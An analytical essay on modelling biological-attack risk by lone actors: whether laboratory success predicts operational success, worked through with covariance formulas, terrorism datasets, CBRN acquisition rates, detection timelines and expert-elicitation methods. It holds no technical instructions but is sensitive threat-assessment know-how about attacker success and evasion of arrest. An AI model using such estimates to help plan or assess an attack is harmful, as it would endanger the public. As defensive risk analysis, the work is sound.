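Professional standing means having a position in which biological work is normal. A working biologist is more likely to have the relevant laboratory skills and can more easily give a legitimate-sounding reason for acquiring materials. Righetti cites this as a reason to assign people with biology doctorates an operational rate at least twice that of the other groups, so the model already includes most of the effect of professional standing as a difference between groups. Some of the effect would remain within the group of STEM graduates, which includes both people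 with jobs in biology and people who haven't entered a laboratory since university.

Standing also has operational disadvantages. Colleagues may notice unusual behaviour, and Righetti mentions that professionals an actor asks for help could alert the authorities. He gives biologists a higher rate because he judges the advantages to be larger.

### Selection and causation

Laboratory success might also change the people who achieve it, though the shared-cause argument doesn't require this. Someone who spends months getting a difficult procedure to work may become better at planning or at recovering from mistakes. That would raise the rate of operational success given laboratory success, even if everyone had started out identical.

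Suppose all 10,000 actors start with a 1% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 20% chance of succeeding operationally, but anyone who succeeds in the laboratory learns enough to raise their operational chance to 60%. The conditional rate is then 60% and about 60 people could do both, as with two types. The number who could do only the operational work is also nearly the same (1,980 here, 1,942 with two types). An analyst who knew only how many people succeeded at each stage would struggle to tell selection from learning.

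For a fixed group, the estimate is the same whether the 60% comes from selection or learning, because P(O | L) includes both effects. The difference matters if an instructor or an AI system starts helping actors through the laboratory work. Suppose an instructor gets 100 randomly chosen actors through it. If the 60% came from selection, only about 20 of them would succeed operationally, because the instructor hasn't turned them into the capable type. If it came from learning, as many as 60 might, provided they learn as much with an instructor as they would have alone.

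People who persist for a year probably differ from those who quit after a month, and they have also had more practice. Righetti gives a simplified example in which an actor has a 10% chance of success after one attempt and a 50% chance after three. Three attempts with a 10% chance each would give only a 27% chance overall, so the later attempts in his example must be more likely to succeed than the first.

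Doing the early stages well can also make success in later stages more likely. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) discusses steps such as reconnaissance, which an attacker arguably can't fail but can do well or badly. Its model conditions each step only on whether the attacker passed the previous one, and the paper acknowledges that this leaves out partial successes and failures. A yes-or-no variable for L has the same limitation, since it treats someone who barely succeeded after many attempts like someone who succeeded easily.

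### Reasons for a weak or negative correlation

One objection is that technical and logistical skill may be distinct. For example, a careful experimenter may be naive about the police.

If laboratory and operational work require different skills, the adjustment shrinks but need not disappear. Suppose that only half of the capable actors in the two-type example have the 70% chance of operational success, while the other half are good only in the laboratory and have the same 19% chance as everyone else. The conditional rate falls from 60% to 39%, but the unconditional rate barely changes, so the adjustment factor is still about 2. The adjustment would disappear only if laboratory ability did not predict operational ability at all, which seems unlikely when both kinds of work require planning and persistence.

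Detection is a more serious problem, because persevering could raise the actor's risk of being caught. Righetti notes that as time passes people may become more skilled, but they are also more likely to become discouraged, run out of money or be arrested. If the risk of arrest grows faster than skill does, the persistent actors who dominate the laboratory successes would have the worst operational prospects. For example, if the operational rates in the perseverance table were 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% instead of rising from 15% to 45%, P(O) would be 22% and P(O | L) only 13%. The independent product would then overestimate the number of people who could do both.

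The available data on arrests are weak, but they make a fall that steep look unlikely. Righetti cites a study in which the average lone-wolf terrorist went 1,900 days between a first preparatory act and arrest, with 80% lasting more than a year. Suppose that the rising operational rates in the table leave out the risk of arrest over time, and that this risk is constant, with 80% of actors still free after a year. The 45% rate for a year-long effort would fall to 36%, and the rates for shorter efforts would fall by less. P(O) would then be 19% and P(O | L) about 33%, so the extra time would weaken the correlation without reversing it.

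It isn't clear how much illegal activity those people engaged in before their arrest. Someone who spends most of a year thinking about an attack runs less risk of arrest than someone who spends it acquiring materials. Righetti therefore treats the study as an upper bound on operational success, and the risk of arrest for a persistent actor could be higher than 20% a year.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the 2001 anthrax letters

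In *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, Bleek calls the cult's 1990s programme the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme discovered so far. He counts it and the anthrax letters mailed to American news organisations and Congress in 2001 as the only two known non-state efforts of their kind.

Aum's biological programme failed, although the cult did carry out a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to Bleek, repeated failures didn't dissuade it. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) examines the difficulties the cult encountered. That research drew on extensive interviews with key members, some of them on death row, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Righetti, drawing on Danzig's work, mentions a lack of hands-on skill and poor working conditions as possible reasons for the biological failures, so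 the trouble may have involved both L and O.

The case shows that perseverance doesn't guarantee laboratory success, but it is much weaker evidence about correlation. If the subway attack counts as evidence that Aum could handle operational work, the cult was operationally capable but failed in the laboratory. The first comparison of 10,000 imagined actors included 1,980 like this when the stages were independent and 1,950 when they were correlated, so finding one more hardly favours either hypothesis. Aum was also a large organisation, so its record can't show whether a person who is good at technical work tends to be good at operational work too.

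The 2001 anthrax letters are closer to a lone-wolf case. The FBI's suspect was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher then aged 55. If he sent them, one person with long technical experience and professional standing managed both the technical work and the delivery. That fits the shared-cause argument but does not confirm it.

But the letters are known because they arrived, and anyone who completes an attack alone must have managed both stages. Finding someone who could do both by looking at a completed attack therefore favours neither correlation nor independence. Finding such a person by picking an actor at random from the 10,000 would favour correlation by 50 to 20, the numbers who could do both in the two versions. To estimate P(O | L), an analyst would also need to know about people who succeeded in the laboratory and then failed or gave up, and few of them would appear in public records.

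Benmelech and Berrebi encountered a version of this problem. An earlier study by Berrebi had found a much larger share of educated people among Palestinian suicide bombers than theirs did. They attribute the difference partly to the different periods the studies covered and partly to the possibility that the earlier data excluded bombers who failed. If educated bombers fail less often, leaving out the failures makes the group look more educated than it was.

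Even an unbiased sample would have to be much larger. With a single laboratory-capable actor who then succeeded operationally, a standard 95% confidence interval for the conditional rate runs from 2.5% to 100%, which includes every value anyone has proposed. Adding Aum wouldn't narrow the interval, because the conditional rate covers only actors who succeeded in the laboratory, and Aum failed there. The two cases also differ in group size, decade and expertise, so combining them would mix several questions.

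### Ability and intent

Ability may also be linked to intent, which Righetti models as R, the radicalization rate. Several of his interviewees thought biologists might have a higher rate because they are more aware that biological weapons are an option. People may also be more willing to try something they expect to succeed at. A year-long project with a 1% chance of working is less attractive than a three-month project with a 20% chance. Righetti therefore gives people with biology doctorates a rate of about 0.3 per million per year, ten times his rate for STEM graduates.

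Benmelech and Berrebi provide a loose parallel. In their sample, 18% of the suicide bombers had gone beyond high school, compared with 8% of the Palestinian population. Educated people may have been more willing to volunteer, or organisations may have preferred to recruit them. Only the first explanation would apply to a lone wolf, who has no recruiter.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a seemingly opposite view, which it attributes to Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. In this view, few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one. An AI system could increase the danger by giving people who want to use such a weapon the skills to make it.

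The two views are compatible. Righetti's figures of 150,000 biology doctorates and 0.3 attempts per million of them a year imply that one such person would make an attempt about every 22 years. The overlap is almost empty, even though he assumes that biologists are more likely to try than anyone else. Both traits are so rare that very few people would have both, whether the correlation between them were positive, negative or zero.

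Whether capable actors are more or less likely than others to attempt an attack still affects the final risk estimate. In the two-type example, 94% of the people who could do both kinds of work are capable actors. If capable actors were three times as likely as the others to attempt an attack, the expected number of attempts by people who could succeed would be about 8 times what an analyst would get by multiplying the average rates for L, O and R. If they were only a third as likely, perhaps because they had better careers to lose, the expected number would be 1.1 times the analyst's figure, and the link with intent would cancel nearly all of the correction for the correlation between L and O.

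Righetti links ability to intent only by using different radicalization rates for his three groups. Within each group, he uses the same rate for people who could do the work and people who couldn't. He leaves a formal model of the connection between L and R for future research.

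## When success is mostly luck, and other cases where the adjustment is small

Righetti allows one exception to the argument for conditioning, when laboratory success is mostly luck and conditioning therefore changes little. The everyday meaning of "luck" is too vague to determine when this exception applies.

Suppose each actor has their own chance of laboratory success, l, and their own chance of operational success, o. Laboratory success is *pure luck* if l is the same for everyone. The actors who succeed are then a random draw from the group, so we learn nothing about them from their success. Anything about an actor that raises or lowers l counts as skill, including perseverance and money. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) uses a similar distinction, defining skill as a person's stable attributes and luck as randomness independent of those attributes.

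Whether success is luck depends on the group as well as the task. *Ludometrics* (2018), which is about measuring luck in games, uses the term "returns to skill" for how much differences in skill within a population determine results. If a hundred equally good surgeons attempt the same difficult operation, luck determines which of them succeed, even though nobody without surgical training could do it.

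### The adjustment-factor formula

The average of l across the group is P(L), and the average of o is P(O). Assume that an actor's two outcomes are independent once we know the actor's traits. That actor's chance of doing both is then l × o, and averaging over the group gives:

**P(L and O) = average of (l × o) = P(L) × P(O) + Cov(l, o)**

The covariance of the two chances is their correlation, r, times their standard deviations. Dividing everything by P(L) × P(O) gives the adjustment factor:

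**P(O | L) / P(O) = 1 + r × CV(l) × CV(o)**

CV is the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It measures how much actors' chances differ relative to the average chance. In the earlier example with two types of actor, CV(l) is 5.6 and CV(o) is 0.36. The correlation r is exactly 1, because the type with the higher laboratory chance also has the higher operational chance. The factor is 1 + 5.6 × 0.36, or about 3. (The yes-or-no outcomes in that example have a correlation of only 0.10, so r is a different number from the correlation coefficient in the earlier sections.)

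The factor is 1 if CV(l), CV(o) or r is zero. CV(l) is zero when laboratory success is pure luck, CV(o) is zero when everyone has the same operational chance, and r is zero when actors who are better in the laboratory are no better or worse than others at operational work.

The formula accounts for selection but not for learning, and learning could raise P(O | L) above P(O) even if laboratory success were pure luck. A single piece of luck that helps at both stages, such as an inheritance halfway through, would have the same effect.

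Software engineers reached a special case of this formula in the 1980s. They hoped that two versions of a safety-critical program would rarely fail together if separate teams wrote them. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research, explains a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee in which some inputs are harder than others. Seeing one version fail suggests that the input is hard, which raises the chance that the other version fails too. The probability of the second failure, given the first, exceeds the average failure rate by the variance in difficulty divided by that average. The adjustment factor is 1 + CV² because the same difficulty affects both versions.

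The review's worked example has five possible inputs. One makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure, while the others cause failures 10% to 70% of the time. A randomly chosen version fails on 0.58% of inputs. Squaring that rate gives a 0.0034% chance that two versions fail together, but the correct figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. The versions fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which the review describes as very unlikely in real problems.

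Experiments support this. In 1986 Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases and found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) ran the same kind of test on programs written by AI agents and found 429 cases in which at least two versions failed together, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

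If inputs to a program vary this much in difficulty, people very likely vary in their chance of completing months of laboratory work. But two versions of a program do the same task, while laboratory and operational work are different tasks, so r could be well below 1. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a later model that replaces the variance with a covariance. The covariance can be negative, and then the two versions fail together less often than they would if they were independent.

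### From skill to luck

A rare outcome isn't necessarily due to luck. In each row of the next table, about 1% of the 10,000 actors succeed in the laboratory. Capable actors still make up 2% of the group and have a 70% chance of operational success, compared with 19% for the others. The rows differ only in how likely capable actors and the others are to succeed in the laboratory.

| Capable actors' laboratory chance | Others' laboratory chance | Share of successes by capable actors | P(O \| L) | Adjustment factor |
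|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 0.2% | 80% | 60% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 0.82% | 20% | 29% | 1.5 |
| 2% | 0.98% | 4% | 21% | 1.05 |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 20% | 1.0 |

The overall probability of laboratory success, P(L), is the same in every row, so an analyst can't use it to determine which row applies. An analyst who argues that "only 1% succeed, so those who do must be exceptional" is assuming the top row. A lottery with a 1% chance of winning has equally few winners, and they are no more skilled than the losers.

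Real data on diseases show the same thing. Valberg, Stensrud and Aalen (2018), in *The surprising implications of familial association in disease risk*, use the *familial relative risk*, which is a person's risk of a disease when a relative has it, divided by the average risk. If relatives share the same underlying risk, this is also 1 + CV². Testicular cancer and leukaemia are about equally rare, with lifetime risks of 0.9% and 0.96%, but the familial relative risk is 5.9 for brothers of men with testicular cancer and 2.0 for leukaemia.

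In the table, the adjustment is large only when capable actors are far better than the others. In the second row they are 12 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, yet the estimate rises by less than half because they are so few that the others still account for 80% of the successes. If they had a 3% chance and everyone else had 0.96%, the adjustment would be only 10%. An analyst can therefore ignore the adjustment without believing that everyone has exactly the same chance.

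The phrase "mostly luck" is harder to interpret. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* measures luck as the share of the variance in outcomes that skill does not explain. On that measure, luck accounts for 69% of the variance in the top row and 98% in the second. Laboratory success is "mostly luck" in both rows, but the adjustment factor is 3.0 in the top row and 1.5 in the second.

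This happens because a yes-or-no outcome is hard to predict for any one person. A capable actor with a 40% chance will still fail more often than not, so most of the variation in who succeeds is unpredictable even for someone who knows every actor's type. But 80% of those who succeed are capable, and P(O | L) depends on that share. Righetti's exception is therefore correct if "mostly luck" means that CV(l) is small, but it can be badly wrong if "mostly luck" means that luck explains most of the variance.

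### When every attempt is luck

Suppose that all actors are equally talented and don't learn from failure, so every attempt at the laboratory work has a 5% chance of success. Of these actors, 90% give up after one failure, and the other 10% are willing to try twenty times. Is laboratory success a matter of luck in this case?

Even when each attempt comes down to luck, actors who are willing to try more often have a better chance overall. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, someone willing to try twenty times has a 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, chance of succeeding. If 9,000 of 10,000 actors try once and the other 1,000 are willing to try twenty times, about 450 of the first group and 640 of the second would succeed. The persistent actors would account for about 59% of the successes, though they are a tenth of the group.

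Whether this changes the operational rate depends on whether persistence also helps with operational success. If persistent actors had a 50% chance of operational success and the others had 17%, P(O) would be 20% and P(O | L) would be 36%, so the adjustment factor would be 1.8. If both groups had a 20% chance, the factor would be 1, even though the actors who succeeded in the laboratory would still be unusually persistent.

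An analyst should therefore look at each actor's chance of success over their whole effort. A trial that gave every participant one attempt would show the same 5% chance for everyone and no sign of skill. It would not capture the selection that occurs when people can decide how long to continue.

The same caution applies to the steps within an attempt. Suppose a procedure has 14 steps, and one type of actor completes each step 75% of the time while another completes it 70% of the time. Someone watching a few steps would struggle to see the difference. But the first type completes all 14 steps 1.8% of the time and the second 0.7%, so the first type is 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

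Persistence matters less when each attempt is likely to succeed. If the chance per attempt were 50%, half of those who tried only once would succeed, and the persistent actors would account for 18% of successes.

### Stages that most people pass

When most people pass the laboratory stage, the adjustment factor is small because it cannot exceed 1 / P(L). Righetti cites a study in which 77% to 90% of first-year science undergraduates could use a micropipette, a basic laboratory instrument, adequately on their first attempt. If using a micropipette were the whole laboratory stage, conditioning on success at it could raise the operational success rate by a factor of at most 1.3, however strongly the two kinds of ability were linked.

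The actual effect would probably be much smaller than the maximum. Suppose capable actors have a 90% chance of laboratory success and the others have 49%. This 41-percentage-point gap is about the same as in the top row of the table, where the factor was 3. But about half of the group now succeeds in the laboratory, and P(O | L) is 21% instead of 20%, for a factor of 1.04. The same gap has much less effect because the average chance of laboratory success is fifty times higher, which makes CV(l) much smaller.

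Similarly, if 95% of the group could do the operational work, the ceiling of 1 / P(O) is only about 1.05. Many of Righetti's interviewees thought the operational challenges were significantly easier than the laboratory ones. If they are right, the conditional rate has less room to exceed the unconditional one. But they also stressed that many lone-wolf terrorists are incompetent and prone to operational mistakes, so a stage that is easy for a competent person may still be hard for much of the group.

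The adjustment is also small if capable actors are common, since a large adjustment requires a small number of actors who are much better than the rest. Valberg and colleagues divide a population into high-risk and low-risk groups and find that if half the population is high-risk, the familial relative risk stays below 2 no matter how large the difference between the groups. If 80% is high-risk, it can't exceed 1.25. The same limit applies to L and O. With two types of actor, conditioning on L can at most replace the whole group with its capable members. If half the group is capable, P(O) is already at least half of the capable actors' operational rate, so the factor can't exceed 2.

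### Groups already divided by skill

Righetti's three education groups already capture some of the correlation, so an analyst who applies the full adjustment within them will count that part twice.

To see how much, take the 10,000 actors from the top row, about 60 of whom could do both kinds of work. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 have a relevant degree, including 150 of the 200 capable actors. The analyst could treat all 10,000 as one group, divide them by degree, or somehow divide them by whether they are capable. The analyst then multiplies P(L) by P(O) within each group and adds up the results.

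| How the analyst divides the actors | Estimate from the independent products | Adjustment still needed | Estimate after applying a factor of 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No division | 20 | 3.0 | 60 |
| By degree | 24 | 2.5 | 71 |
| By capable type | 60 | 1.0 | 179 |

Dividing people by type removes the need for an adjustment because everyone within a group has the same chances of success. Applying the factor of 3 anyway gives 179 people who could do both, which is more than the 100 who could do the laboratory work.

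Separating graduates from non-graduates raises the estimate only from 20 to 24, even though graduates in this example are 27 times as likely to be capable (15% against 0.6%). Most graduates still aren't capable, so P(O) for graduates is only 27%, compared with 69% for graduates who could do the laboratory work. Ignoring the remaining correlation would cause a much larger error here than counting some of it twice.

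Dividing people by education accounts for some shared causes of laboratory and operational success more than others. Righetti's groups already include most of the effect of professional standing, but not that of perseverance. He assumes the same perseverance for all three groups, partly because the experts in the forecasting survey gave similar estimates for people with and without expertise. Any effect of perseverance on the correlation therefore remains within the groups, so adjusting for it doesn't count anything twice. But he suggests that biologists might make more attempts because they expect to succeed. If a later version of the model gave them higher perseverance, the groups would also account for some of this effect.

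### Telling skill from luck in data

A single success is weak evidence of skill. One interviewee with a background in synthetic biology told Righetti that results vary a lot at a critical part of the work, and that some doctoral students get it right on their first try. Those students might be talented or lucky, and we can't tell which from one try.

*The fair reward problem* (2019) describes this with a model in which skill makes a result drift steadily in one direction while luck pushes it randomly up and down. Skill's contribution grows in proportion to time, but luck's typical contribution grows only with the square root of time. If skill adds 1 unit per period and luck typically contributes 10 units after one period, the two are equal after 100 periods. Before then, luck typically affects the result more than skill does.

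The obvious remedy is to have the same people try again. If laboratory success is pure luck with a 1% chance, 1% of those who succeed once will succeed on a fresh second attempt. In the top row of the skill-to-luck table, the figure is 32%. In general, the second-attempt success rate among those who succeeded the first time, divided by P(L), is 1 + CV(l)². The same formula applies to software failures and diseases in families.

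A trial like this would have to be large to detect anything but a strong effect. With 1,000 novices, about 10 would succeed on the first attempt. In the top row, about three of those would succeed again, which would be very unlikely if success were luck. In the second row, the repeat success rate is only 2.6%. Even with 10,000 novices, the analyst would expect two or three repeat successes, compared with one if success were luck, and that difference could easily be chance. A trial much bigger than anyone is likely to run could therefore miss an adjustment of 1.5.

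A modest repeat rate is also compatible with large differences between people. *Disease-specific prospective family study cohorts enriched for familial risk* points out that even when having an affected close relative only doubles the risk of a disease, the quarter of people at highest familial risk may have 20 times the risk of the lowest quarter.

People who compete repeatedly leave much larger records. *Luck and the Law* (Getty, Li and colleagues, 2018) studied fantasy sports, in which players pick teams of real athletes and score points based on how those athletes perform. FanDuel, a fantasy sports company, supplied the data and part of the funding. The company had an interest in the result because American law treats games of skill and games of chance differently, but the paper states that FanDuel had no editorial control.

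Getty and colleagues used tests proposed by Levitt, Miles and Rosenfield, who ask whether players have different expected results, whether known characteristics predict those results, whether players' actions affect them, and whether they persist over time. To test persistence, Getty's team compared each player's share of wins in the first and second halves of the season. They also found that the 90% of players with the fewest entries won 48% of the time on average, while the group with the most entries won 61%. In a game of pure chance, everyone would have the same expected share of wins.

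The test of whether actions matter is less useful for threat models, because it doesn't show whether people differ in skill. Line-ups chosen by real players beat randomly generated ones between 62% and 95% of the time, depending on the sport and how the random line-ups were generated. This shows that choosing well helps, but every player might choose equally well. Similarly, a laboratory task can require great skill even if everyone attempting it is equally skilled, and only differences in skill affect P(O | L).

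Getty and colleagues also had to correct for quitting. Players tended to stop after a run of losses, which made those who played only a few games look less skilled than they were. They removed everyone's last five games to reduce this bias. Records of people attempting difficult laboratory work would have the same problem, and it would be harder to fix because many would give up after one or two attempts.

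*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) followed repeated attempts in three datasets: 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, 58,111 start-up companies, and 170,350 attacks by terrorist organisations. An attack counted as successful if it killed at least one person. If success were only chance, people's last failure before succeeding should be no better than their first. It was better in all three datasets, although the evidence for start-ups was weaker. But runs of failure were longer than either chance or steady learning would predict.

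They found no significant difference in first-attempt performance between people who eventually succeeded and those who didn't. After that, the first group improved and made their next attempts sooner, while the second group didn't improve. If laboratory work is similar, a test that gives everyone one attempt could make people look equally able when their chances of success over a year are very different.

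They also found that people who eventually succeeded had failed about as many times beforehand as people who gave up. This doesn't show that persistence is unimportant, although it appears to contradict the example in which persistent actors dominate. The same result would occur if every attempt had the same chance of success and everyone who failed had the same chance of quitting, and willingness to continue would still raise a person's chance of eventual success. The terrorism data also concern organisations, and a fatal attack combines technical and operational success, so the data can't show whether one kind of success predicts the other.

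Researchers could also check whether success on one laboratory task predicts success on another. If it does, the people who succeed differ in something more general than knowledge of one procedure, although this could still be skill that is useful only in laboratories. To test whether it also helps with operational work, researchers would need a second task that is more like that work, such as planning a complicated but harmless project. If success in the laboratory didn't predict success at planning, the cause could be luck or specialised skill. The adjustment would be small either way, because luck makes CV(l) small and specialised skill makes r small.

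## Ways to estimate the conditional rate

Nobody has measured operational success among people who had already shown they could do the laboratory work, so an analyst has to start with success rates for other groups and estimate how different the rate would be for the few who pass the laboratory stage.

### The evidence on operational success

Righetti collects success rates from records of terrorist plots, studies of lone attackers and a survey. These bear most directly on the operational rate:

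| Evidence | Whom it counts | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| CBRN database, all cases | Terrorists who tried to get a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Obtaining one | 45% (263 of 581) |
| CBRN database, narrowed | Individuals who sought biological agents | Obtaining one | 21% (10 of 48) |
| Carus (2001) | Terrorists interested in biological weapons in the 20th century | Obtaining one | 57% (8 of 14) |
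| Studies of leakage | Lone attackers | Not revealing specific plans | 74–79% |
| Global Terrorism Database | Recorded terrorist attacks | Killing anyone | 25% in Europe, 11% in the US |
| Forecasting Research Institute survey | Hypothetical STEM graduates | Acquiring one material | 10% (median expert) |

None of these sources counts only people who could do the technical work, but the mismatch is different in each.

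In the CBRN database, an actor who obtained a weapon had usually managed some technical work as well as the logistics, so the 21% is closer to a joint probability than to an operational rate. If half of the 48 individuals had the technical ability that their attempt required, the operational rate among that half would be 42%. The 21% may also be too high, because successes are easier to observe than failed attempts and the database probably misses some failures. In addition, 35 of the 48 cases are labeled "toxin". A toxin is a poison that can't spread from person to person, so most of these people were attempting something other than what the model describes. Even without these problems, the 95% confidence interval for 10 successes in 48 attempts is roughly 10% to 35%.

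Carus's 14 cases have the same two problems, and the interval around the 57% estimate is even wider, from 29% to 82%. Righetti expects 57% to be too high.

The leakage studies measure how often lone attackers tell others what they are planning. Two of them found that 26% and 21% of attackers revealed specific intentions or details. If everyone who does this fails, at most 74% to 79% can succeed. A third study counted leakage of any kind and found it in 76% of cases, which by the same reasoning would limit success to 24%. But someone can tell a friend about a plan and still carry it out, so neither limit is firm. These studies cover lone attackers in general, not specifically those with technical skill.

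The Global Terrorism Database mostly covers plots that got as far as an attack, and may leave out those that police stopped or the plotters abandoned. An attack can also fail to kill anyone for technical reasons, such as a faulty device. Righetti treats the database's rates as lower bounds because he thinks that some of the failures were technical and that explosives attract more police attention than biology does.

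Two features of the survey bias the estimate in opposite directions. It asked about all STEM graduates, not just laboratory-capable ones, so Righetti treats the answers as a lower bound. But it asked only about acquiring one material, and someone who manages that can still fail at setting up a laboratory, avoiding detection or dispersal, so 10% is too high an estimate of the whole operational rate for those graduates. A large cluster of the experts gave figures far above the median, and some of them cited private tests of the safeguards.

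Righetti concludes that the rate for novices in general might be around 20%, with a range of 10% to 60%. He writes in an appendix that he has "already conditioned on laboratory success", which is true of his final estimate but not of most of the sources he based it on.

### One group, five methods

Take the 10,000 actors again, with P(L) = 1% and P(O) = 20%. Here is what five methods give for the conditional operational rate:

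| Method | What the analyst has to supply | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Holistic adjustment | An overall judgement | 50% |
| Direct question | Experts' judgement of laboratory-capable actors | Any value |
| Finer groups | Sizes and success rates of three ability groups | 43% |
| THERP dependence levels | A choice of low, moderate or high | 24%, 31% or 60% |
| Latent normal model | A correlation of 0.3 | 48% |

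Three of the methods give results close to 50%, but they don't confirm each other, because each depends on an input that somebody chose because it seemed plausible. The methods differ mainly in the kind of judgement they require and how easily someone else can check it.

### Holistic adjustment

Righetti thought that 20% was too low for novices who could do the laboratory work, and in his main text he raised it to 50%, an adjustment factor of 2.5. The tables in his report use lower figures. He decided against a formal correlation parameter to keep the model transparent and easy to amend. Anyone who disagrees with the 50% can replace it and see how the result changes.

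His reason for choosing 50% instead of 35% or 70% is harder to see. An analyst can make such a jump easier to examine by dividing it among the four broad categories of operational challenge. If each had a 67% success rate and they were independent, the overall rate would be 20%. Raising each to 84% would give 50%. Analysts can debate whether laboratory-capable people would acquire materials 84% of the time instead of 67% more easily than they can debate the overall jump. The four challenges are probably not independent, so this is only a rough check.

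The NRC's recent dependency method for nuclear safety analysis is a more thorough version. The analyst asks how one human failure changes the circumstances of later tasks, identifies which parts of those tasks it affects, and recalculates their failure probabilities. The same method could be applied to success. The patience that got an actor through the laboratory stage would help with most of the later challenges, but the time it took could make detection more likely. An analyst who considers each challenge separately might therefore lower the success rate for avoiding detection and raise the others, a difference that a single overall adjustment would hide.

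### Asking experts directly

The simplest way to avoid using P(O) by mistake is to ask only for the conditional rate. Righetti did this with the six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his estimates. The reviewers' instructions explained the multiple-stage fallacy with an example. If only 1% of STEM graduates would succeed at the laboratory work, those people might be very skilled and determined, so the reviewer would "likely want to use a higher value" for the operational rate.

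One reviewer didn't know how to condition one kind of success on the other because the two were "too intertwined". This difficulty is a problem with the question. Another reviewer objected that the person who handles the science might be terrible at operational security. That is an argument for a weak correlation, which the reviewer could express by giving a conditional rate close to 20%.

It might help to ask experts a more concrete question: "Imagine 100 STEM graduates who have each completed the laboratory work in a trial. How many would also overcome the real-world obstacles?" Experts can answer this without thinking about conditional probability. Researchers could also ask for the operational rate after three, six and twelve months of effort, as the forecasting survey did for the laboratory rate, and combine the answers with estimates of how long people keep trying.

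If an analyst tells experts to expect a higher value and they then give 40%, it isn't clear how much of the increase is their own opinion. The analyst could give half of them the instruction and the other half only the concrete question, although eleven reviewers would be too few to show a difference unless it was very large.

The answers are also hard to check, because success rates of 1% for the laboratory work and 20% for the operational work are consistent with any conditional rate. It is more useful here to ask the reverse: how many of 100 people who could do the operational work could also do the laboratory work? The answer can't be more than 5, because 1% is a twentieth of 20%. An expert who says 10 has contradicted their other estimates, while one who says 2 or 3 has implied a conditional rate of 40% or 60%.

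Another check is to ask experts how many people could do both stages. Righetti's reviewers first spent about ten minutes on a quick estimate of how many people could in theory engineer a virus, then two to four hours on the separate parameters. Suppose an expert's quick estimate was 50 of the 10,000 actors, and they later gave 1% and 20% for the two stages. These answers would be consistent only if the conditional rate were 50%. The quick estimate could easily be the wrong one, but the expert would have to decide which answer to change.

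### Finer groups

An analyst can also multiply the two rates within groups of similar people, as in the earlier calculation with different lengths of perseverance. Here is a division by ability:

| Ability | Actors | Could do the laboratory work | Operational rate | Could do both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 500 | 60 | 55% | 33 |
| Middle | 2,500 | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| Low | 7,000 | 10 | 14% | 1 |
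| All | 10,000 | 100 | 20% | 43 |

This method gives a conditional rate of 43%, although the analyst supplied neither a correlation nor a conditional rate. It would give 32% if the high and middle groups were merged, and 20% if everyone were in one group. If people within the three groups still differ in ways that help at both stages, the true rate is above 43%.

The drawback of this method is that it needs more estimates. Righetti's model needs values for A, L, O and R in each of three education groups, which makes 12. Dividing each group into three levels of ability would make 36, and there is no census of high-ability novices to draw on. However, the analyst could then give each ability level its own radicalization rate, which is awkward with the other four methods.

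A *Bayesian network* represents the same information as a diagram. Arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. Here, arrows would run from ability to laboratory success and to operational success, and the table above contains all the rates needed to fill in the network. If the analyst enters that an actor has succeeded in the laboratory, the probability that this actor has high ability rises from 5% to 60%, and the operational rate rises from 20% to 43%.

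The arithmetic is the same as for the groups, but the diagram clearly shows which shared causes the analyst has included. The analyst can also add more causes. Adding money as a second cause, with two levels, would double the number of laboratory and operational rates from 6 to 12. Murray and colleagues' method, with its common causes, has this structure. A network that only has an arrow from each step to the next would need the conditional rate as an input, which is what the analyst is trying to estimate.

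### The dependence levels of human reliability analysis

*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) presents the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which adjusts error probabilities for dependence between tasks. An operator who has just made one mistake may be more likely to make the next. The analyst picks one of five levels of dependence, based on factors such as how closely the two tasks are related and how soon one follows the other, and applies the formula for that level.

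*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives formulas for the probability of failure after an earlier failure. In the table below, p is the probability without dependence, and the last column applies the formulas to success after an earlier success, with p = 20%.

| Level | Formula | Weight on certainty | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
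| Zero | p | 0% | 20% |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 5% | 24% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 14.3% | 31% |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 50% | 60% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Each formula is a weighted average of p and 1. If the weight on 1 is a, the conditional rate is p + a(1 − p). Righetti's increase from 20% to 50% corresponds to a weight of 37.5%, between moderate and high.

An analyst has to apply the formulas to success here, because applying them to failure gives an impossible answer even at low dependence. The operational failure rate is 80%, so the low-dependence formula gives a rate of (1 + 19 × 0.8) / 20 = 81% for actors who failed in the laboratory. The other 19% of those 9,900 actors, or 1,881 people, could do the operational work. Reaching the total of 2,000 would require another 119 operationally capable actors, but only 100 actors are laboratory-capable. This happens because 99%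 of the group fails in the laboratory, so a small change in the operational rate among those who fail requires a very large change among the few who succeed.

According to Yang and Park, the weights of 5%, 14.3% and 50% had no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

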